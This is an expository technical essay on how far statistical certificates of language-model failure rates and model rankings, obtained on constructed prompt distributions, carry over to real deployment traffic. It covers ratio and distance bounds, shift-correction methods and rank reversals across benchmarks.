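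The comparison with crash tests holds for a claim such as "this model often produces biased text when someone puts this jailbreak in front of the request". Both tests deliberately impose the same harsh condition on every product, and a bad result reveals a real weakness. Similarly, the driving certificates in Chaudhary and colleagues' *Lumos* show that Qwen2-VL does badly on right turns in heavy rain, and a reader doesn't need to know how often it rains to learn this.

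Engineers chose frontal and side impacts for crash tests because accident records showed that such crashes kill many people. Public authorities also count road deaths, so nobody has to infer the death rate from crash tests. There are hardly any comparable public counts for chatbots, so it is tempting to read a certificate as if it were such a count.

Car crash tests can also be ranked fairly reliably by difficulty, since a car that protects its driver at 64 km/h will nearly always do so at 40. No such ranking is known for prompts. On Decoding Trust, for example, Vicuna 13B resisted the altered copies of a jailbreak better than the original. A model that passes what looks like the harder test may therefore fail the easier one.

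Even with cars, a good result may not extend to a slightly different crash. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that insurers fund, introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. It rated only three of the first 11 cars good or acceptable, although manufacturers had been doing well for years in a test with a wider overlap, for which they had designed their cars. Language model developers can likewise tune their models to any stress test that becomes popular, and fresh random prompts from the same program would not prevent this.

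The defence is weakest when a certificate is used for more than describing the test. The guidance for LLMCert-B describes its certificates as "reliable, quantitative risk assessments" and suggests using them to pick a model with acceptable risk. Risk depends on how often a situation arises and what happens when it does. A bank choosing between two models for its help desk would learn from the certificates which one resists a jailbreak better, but that model might make more mistakes with ordinary customers.

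A developer who uses stress tests only to find faults still needs to know roughly how often each fault occurs, because there are usually more faults than anyone has time to fix. Jones and colleagues point out that searching for harmful behaviour can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in practice. The developer could spend months on faults as rare as Adams's 5,000-year ones. To find faults and also estimate the failure rate, the developer can test difficult cases more often than they occur in real use, then correct for this when calculating the rate. Zhao notes that the corrected estimate can be unbiased, but the calculation requires the frequency of each case in real use, which a stress test does not measure.

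## What a bound or a ranking implies for other prompts

If a company knows how much its users' prompts differ from those used to certify a model, it can calculate a limit on how often the model will fail in use.

Write P for the constructed distribution and Q for the deployment distribution. Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on prompt x, with the same model, settings and detector in both places. The two failure rates are weighted sums of the same f:

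r_P = Σ P(x) f(x)  and  r_Q = Σ Q(x) f(x)

Only the weights differ, so we need to know how far a change of weights can raise the sum.

### Two limits on the failure rate in use

Suppose no prompt is more than M times as likely under Q as under P, so Q(x) ≤ M × P(x) for every x. Replacing Q(x) in the sum by M × P(x) can only make it larger:

r_Q = Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ Σ M P(x) f(x) = M × r_P

A model that passes all 50 trials may have a failure rate of up to 7.1% under P. If M is 5, its failure rate in use is at most 5 × 7.1%, or about 36%. If M is above 14, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless.

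This ratio bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which every failure falls on a prompt that users send M times as often as the sampler draws it. A certificate doesn't show which prompts fail, so it can't rule this case out.

The other limit uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of prompts. It is also the share of probability that you would have to move to turn P into Q:

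d = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common. To get the limit, subtract one failure rate from the other:

r_Q − r_P = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) f(x)

Drop the terms where Q(x) is smaller than P(x), since they can only lower the sum. In the remaining terms f(x) is at most 1, so the sum is at most the total by which Q exceeds P, which is d. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction, so

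|r_Q − r_P| ≤ d

With d = 0.2, a failure rate of up to 7.1% under P becomes up to 27% in use.

The two limits respond very differently to extra draws. Here each certificate comes from a sample without failures:

| Draws | Upper limit under P | Limit in use if M = 5 | Limit in use if d = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7.1% | 36% | 27% |
| 250 | 1.5% | 7.3% | 21% |
| 3,688 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 20% |

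A tester who knew M could therefore get a useful limit by drawing enough prompts, even if M were fairly large. But with a distance of 0.2, the limit stays at 20% or higher no matter how many prompts the tester draws.

The ratio bound also applies to successes, so a low certified success rate can guarantee a minimum failure rate in use. If the certified success rate is at most 0.42 and M is 2, the success rate in use is at most 0.84, so the model fails on at least 16% of real prompts.

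### Real prompts that the sampler cannot produce

If users send even one prompt that has probability zero under P, no value of M is large enough. The distance d is still defined, but it is at least as large as the share of real prompts outside the support of P. If all real prompts are outside it, d is 1 and the limit is useless.

When only some real prompts fall outside the certified distribution, you can count all of those as failures and apply the ratio bound to the rest. If 10% are outside and M is 5 for the others, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5 × 7.1% + 10%, or about 46%.

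Most published distributions exclude nearly all ordinary prompts. The Wikidata5m questions use arrow notation, and every prefix in the jailbreak mixture is an altered copy of one long jailbreak. A help desk would receive almost no prompts like these, so the distance between its prompt distribution and either of these is practically 1.

Being inside the support may not help either, because each random-token prefix has a probability of about 10^−450. If a prompt with one particular prefix made up a billionth of real traffic, M would be at least 10^441.

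The model's failure rate in use may still be far lower than under P. But to infer from a certificate that the model rarely fails in use, you need some further reason to think that it behaves similarly on real prompts and the constructed ones.

### Why M and the distance are hard to estimate for text

For a simple sampler, you can compute P(x) from the code. But the company knows Q only through its logs, where most long prompts occur once. A prompt that appears once in a million logged prompts may have a true frequency of one in a million or one in a trillion. M also depends on the prompt with the largest ratio, which may not be in the logs.

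Counting doesn't work for the distance either. Two samples of 1,000 long prompts from the same distribution would probably share no prompts, so comparing them directly would give a distance of 1, when the true value is 0.

A tester can instead train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If it is right a fraction a of the time on equal numbers of new prompts from each source, then, apart from sampling error,

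d ≥ 2a − 1

A classifier that tells the two prompt distributions apart with 90% accuracy shows that the distance d between them is at least 0.8. This lower bound can show that a certificate doesn't carry over, but not that it does, because that requires an upper bound on d. Chance-level accuracy doesn't provide an upper bound, since the classifier may be poor.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio of probabilities directly from text. They add that estimating the total variation distance between two sets of questions and answers requires the correct answers to the new questions.

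Rougher measures of shift exist. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a score called MAUVE to compare samples of English prompts from WildChat. MAUVE converts texts to numerical representations, sorts these into clusters and compares how the two samples are spread over the clusters. Lower scores mean a larger shift. The average was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and only 0.05 between regions such as California and Tokyo. So even two groups of users of the same service can send very different prompts. But the score misses differences within a cluster, so it can't give an upper limit on d.

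### Methods that correct for a shift

Several methods try to adjust a bound for new prompts instead of assuming the worst. An early one appears in *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023), which helps developers choose a system prompt by bounding how badly the model may respond. It considers a developer who has scored responses to one set of prompts (the source) but only unscored prompts from the place where the model will run (the target). In the paper's example, a hospital has clinical notes with summaries from another hospital, but only the notes from its own wards, where the mix of illnesses differs.

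They assume covariate shift, which means that the mix of prompts changes but the scores for any given prompt follow the same distribution in both places. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell source prompts from target prompts. Use its output to estimate w(x), the probability of prompt x in the target divided by its probability in the source, along with a margin of error.
2. Keep each scored source prompt with probability w(x)/b, where b is at least as large as the largest estimated ratio. The kept prompts then occur in roughly the target's proportions.
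3. Compute a bound from the scores of the kept prompts.
4. Loosen the bound to allow for errors in the estimated ratios.

One test used 40,000 scored prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations to bound the median toxicity score on 38,961 prompts from people who had deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Without the correction, the bound was 0.00078, which failed because the observed median was 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was about 19 times the observed value. This is a mild test, because the hostile prompts had hardly changed the median. The median also doesn't show how toxic the worse half of the responses were, and that half contains the serious failures.

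In this procedure b corresponds to M, because only about one prompt in b survives step 2. With b = 5, a certificate's 50 draws would shrink to about ten. If none of those ten failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 31%, not much better than the 36% from the ratio bound.

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, need no prompts from the target, but the user has to supply a limit on how far it can be from the source. They study systems that retrieve passages and add them to the prompt. Their measure is the Hellinger distance, which also runs from 0 to 1:

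H = √(1 − Σ √(P(x) Q(x)))

Let R be the average loss on the source, where each loss lies between 0 and 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the losses. If H is at most ρ, then apart from sampling error the average loss on the target is at most

R + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) σ

For a failure rate of 7.1% and ρ = 0.2, the formula gives a limit of about 28%. The earlier limit would be 35%, because a Hellinger distance of 0.2 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.28. The formula gives a lower limit because it also uses the spread of the losses.

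Kang and colleagues tested the method on four text-generation datasets with Llama 2 7B. The bounds held, and they remained informative up to ρ = 0.2. But they made the shifted test sets by reweighting existing examples, which let them calculate ρ exactly. A company can't calculate ρ exactly for its users' prompts, and reweighting never introduces a new kind of prompt.

Lin and colleagues adapt conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The set should contain the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and the share of cases in which it does is called coverage. The usual version uses prompts with known answers to set a threshold, and assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution. Their version converts the prompts to embeddings, trains a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, and gives more weight to the old prompts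 that most resemble the new ones.

An earlier weighted method often returned every possible answer for prompts very different from the old ones. Such a set always contains the right answer but is as useless as a failure limit of 100%. Lin and colleagues avoid this by replacing the new prompt's weight with a fixed value, normally the largest weight among the old questions. They report more reliable coverage than the usual version on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, especially when the old and new subjects differ greatly.

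This relies on the embedding preserving everything that affects whether the model answers correctly. Two prompts with the same meaning may have almost the same embedding, but a model can perform very differently on them. Sclar and colleagues found a 76-point gap in accuracy between equivalent prompt formats.

Zollo's and Lin's methods are less useful for certification than they seem, because both need a sample of real prompts and most certification detectors are automatic. A company that has such a sample can run the model and the detector on it directly, without a constructed distribution. If the model passed on all 300 of 300 independently drawn real prompts, its failure rate on the company's traffic would be at most 1.2%, without any correction for shift. The correction is worth making when scoring takes the most work, as when the detector needs a correct answer or a human judge. Outsiders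 who have no real prompts can't use either method.

All three methods also leave out changes to the model's settings, which alter f itself. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) measured the effect on eight models, using a coverage target of 90%. The deployed models ran in compressed 4-bit form at temperature 0.5. On MMLU-Pro exam questions, coverage averaged 90.2% when the threshold came from the same settings. With thresholds from other settings, it fell to 63.9% on average, and to 50.8% with the worst choice for each model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the three figures were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%.

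### A failure rate for each group of prompts

A tester can avoid guessing Q by publishing a separate upper limit for each group of prompts, so that readers can apply their own weights. If uⱼ is the upper limit for group j, wⱼ is its share of the reader's prompts, and w₀ is the share that fits no group, then

r_Q ≤ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₘuₘ + w₀

The last term counts every prompt outside the groups as a failure. Here is an invented example with two companies:

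| Group | Upper limit on failures | Company A's share | Company B's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up one fact | 1.5% | 70% | 20% |
| Summarising a document | 8% | 20% | 25% |
| Comparing several documents | 30% | 5% | 50% |
| Anything else | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Limit for the company |  | 9% | 22% |

More than half of company A's limit comes from the 5% of prompts that the tester didn't cover. Certifying those prompts would help the company more than narrowing any of the other intervals.

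This is easier to apply than the ratio bound because a company can count how many of its prompts fall into each group, but can't estimate the probability of each text. The tester has to publish a rule for sorting prompts that other people can apply to their own logs. The medical half of LLMCert-C is already suitable, since each of its nine patterns has its own certificate. A hospital could weight the nine intervals by how often its doctors ask each kind of question, but Chaudhary and colleagues average them in their main results.

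The intervals also have to be correct all at once. If the intervals for ten groups each have a 5% risk of error, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. Setting each interval at 99.5% confidence brings that chance back to at most 5%, but makes the intervals moderately wider. For 250 draws without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1.5% to 2.4%.

The hardest condition to meet is that, within each group, the model fails no more often on the reader's prompts than on the tester's. Otherwise the problem of unknown weights returns inside the group. For example, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that lets a model answer only when an uncertainty score passes a threshold, to keep the error rate below 10%. The error rate was 7.8% after a change to a formal prompt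 template, but 20.3% after a change to one that asked the model to reason. A reader who sorted prompts by topic would have seen no change in each topic's share of the prompts, even though the error rate was about twice the limit.

Setting a new threshold on examples with the reasoning template reduced the error rate to 6.7%. According to the paper, this requires a few hundred labelled examples. The equivalent for a certificate is to make the format part of the grouping and certify each format that users send.

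### Does the order of models carry over?

A buyer choosing between two models may not need to know either failure rate, as long as the model that does better on the test also does better in use. Rankings are also among the main results the certification papers claim. In the abstract of their AISTATS paper, Chaudhary and colleagues refer to "the first formal performance hierarchies" among the models they tested. In the earlier version of the paper, they rank one model above another if the first model's average lower limit is higher than the second's average upper limit.

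The guarantee for the order of two models is weaker than the guarantee for their failure rates. Let g(x) be the difference between the models' failure probabilities on prompt x, which lies between −1 and 1. By the same argument as before, moving from P to Q can change the average of g by up to 2d, twice as much as either failure rate. A lead of 15 percentage points is therefore guaranteed to survive the move only if d is below 0.075. The order is certain to survive any change in the prompts' weights only if one model does at least as well as the other on every prompt.

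The certificates contain several changes of order. These are average intervals for the probability of an acceptable response:

| Prompts | One model | The other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BOLD, altered jailbreaks | Mistral 7B: 0.22–0.42 | GPT-3.5: 0.44–0.67 |
| Decoding Trust, altered jailbreaks | Mistral 7B: 0.85–0.99 | GPT-3.5: 0.66–0.88 |
| PrimeKG, clean | Phi-3 14B: 0.93–0.98 | Llama 3.2 11B: 0.91–0.97 |
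| PrimeKG, noisy | Phi-3 14B: 0.75–0.85 | Llama 3.2 11B: 0.84–0.92 |

Mistral is far worse than GPT-3.5 on BOLD but clearly better on Decoding Trust. The same reversal appears with the unaltered jailbreak. On PrimeKG, Phi-3 and Llama are close on clean prompts, but with distractors and shuffled text, Phi-3 drops about 15 points and Llama only about 6.

The intervals overlap slightly on both Decoding Trust and noisy PrimeKG, so the rule for ranking models would not count either gap as a difference. But averaging the intervals' limits overstates the uncertainty in the average rate. Each average comes from 2,400 draws on Decoding Trust and 2,250 on PrimeKG, and Hoeffding's inequality would put each within about 3 points of its true value at 95% confidence. The gaps are roughly 15 and 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

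The reversal between BOLD and Decoding Trust could have causes other than the prompts, because one test concerns gender and the other race, and they use different detectors. These differences don't help a buyer choose the less biased model, since Chaudhary and colleagues present both tests in the same paper as measures of counterfactual bias.

The PrimeKG comparison is better controlled because the subject and scoring stay the same. If we treat the midpoints of the intervals as the true values, Phi-3 would do better overall only if at least 84% of a user's prompts were clean. Even that may overstate Phi-3's advantage, since its lead on clean prompts is small enough to be due to chance.

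The order of other pairs of models also changes. On noisy prompts, GPT-4o beats Gemini 1.5 Flash by about 18 points on Wikidata5m but is slightly behind it on PrimeKG. Among the models compressed to 4 bits, Phi-3 14B easily beats the 3-billion-parameter version on clean PrimeKG prompts (0.92–0.97 against 0.83–0.91). On noisy PrimeKG prompts, the smaller model is slightly ahead (0.74–0.83 against 0.71–0.81), though this difference could be due to chance.

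Some rankings do hold across prompt distributions. On both graphs, with and without noise, Llama 3.2 11B beats the 3B model, which beats the 1B model. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are well ahead of Llama 1B in all of these settings. In the bias tests with altered jailbreaks, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro have the three lowest intervals on both datasets, although not in the same order. This suggests that a certificate can often separate strong models from weak ones, but is much less reliable for the close comparisons that buyers usually have to make. Chaudhary and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size in the bias tests.

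A direct check would rank several models by their certificates, then rank them again on the prompts a service receives. Nobody appears to have published such a check. For bias, the nearest evidence is Lum and colleagues' comparison of short tests with longer writing tasks, but it didn't use real users' prompts.

Seegmiller and Preum used real prompts, but they studied the effects of training. They divided WildChat's users into eight groups by how early they joined and how many prompts they sent, then trained copies of the same base model on different groups' prompts. GPT-4o compared pairs of models on new prompts from one group, and the model trained on that group's prompts beat the model trained on another group's in 88% of comparisons on average. Each group supplied the new prompts in turn, so an average this high is possible only if most pairs of models reversed their ranking when the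 new prompts came from the other model's group.

The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each was trained on data from a narrow group of users. Heavy users who repeat similar requests may also have enlarged the effect. Commercial chatbots are trained on much broader data and would probably change rank less often. But every prompt in the study came from a real user of the same service, so a ranking can depend on the choice of users even when all the prompts are real.

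Publishing results by group would let a buyer check how much a ranking depends on the mix of prompts. If the same model leads in every group, and its lead within each group carries over to the buyer's prompts, then it leads however the groups are weighted. If different models lead in different groups, the buyer has to find out how common each kind of prompt is in their own use before choosing.
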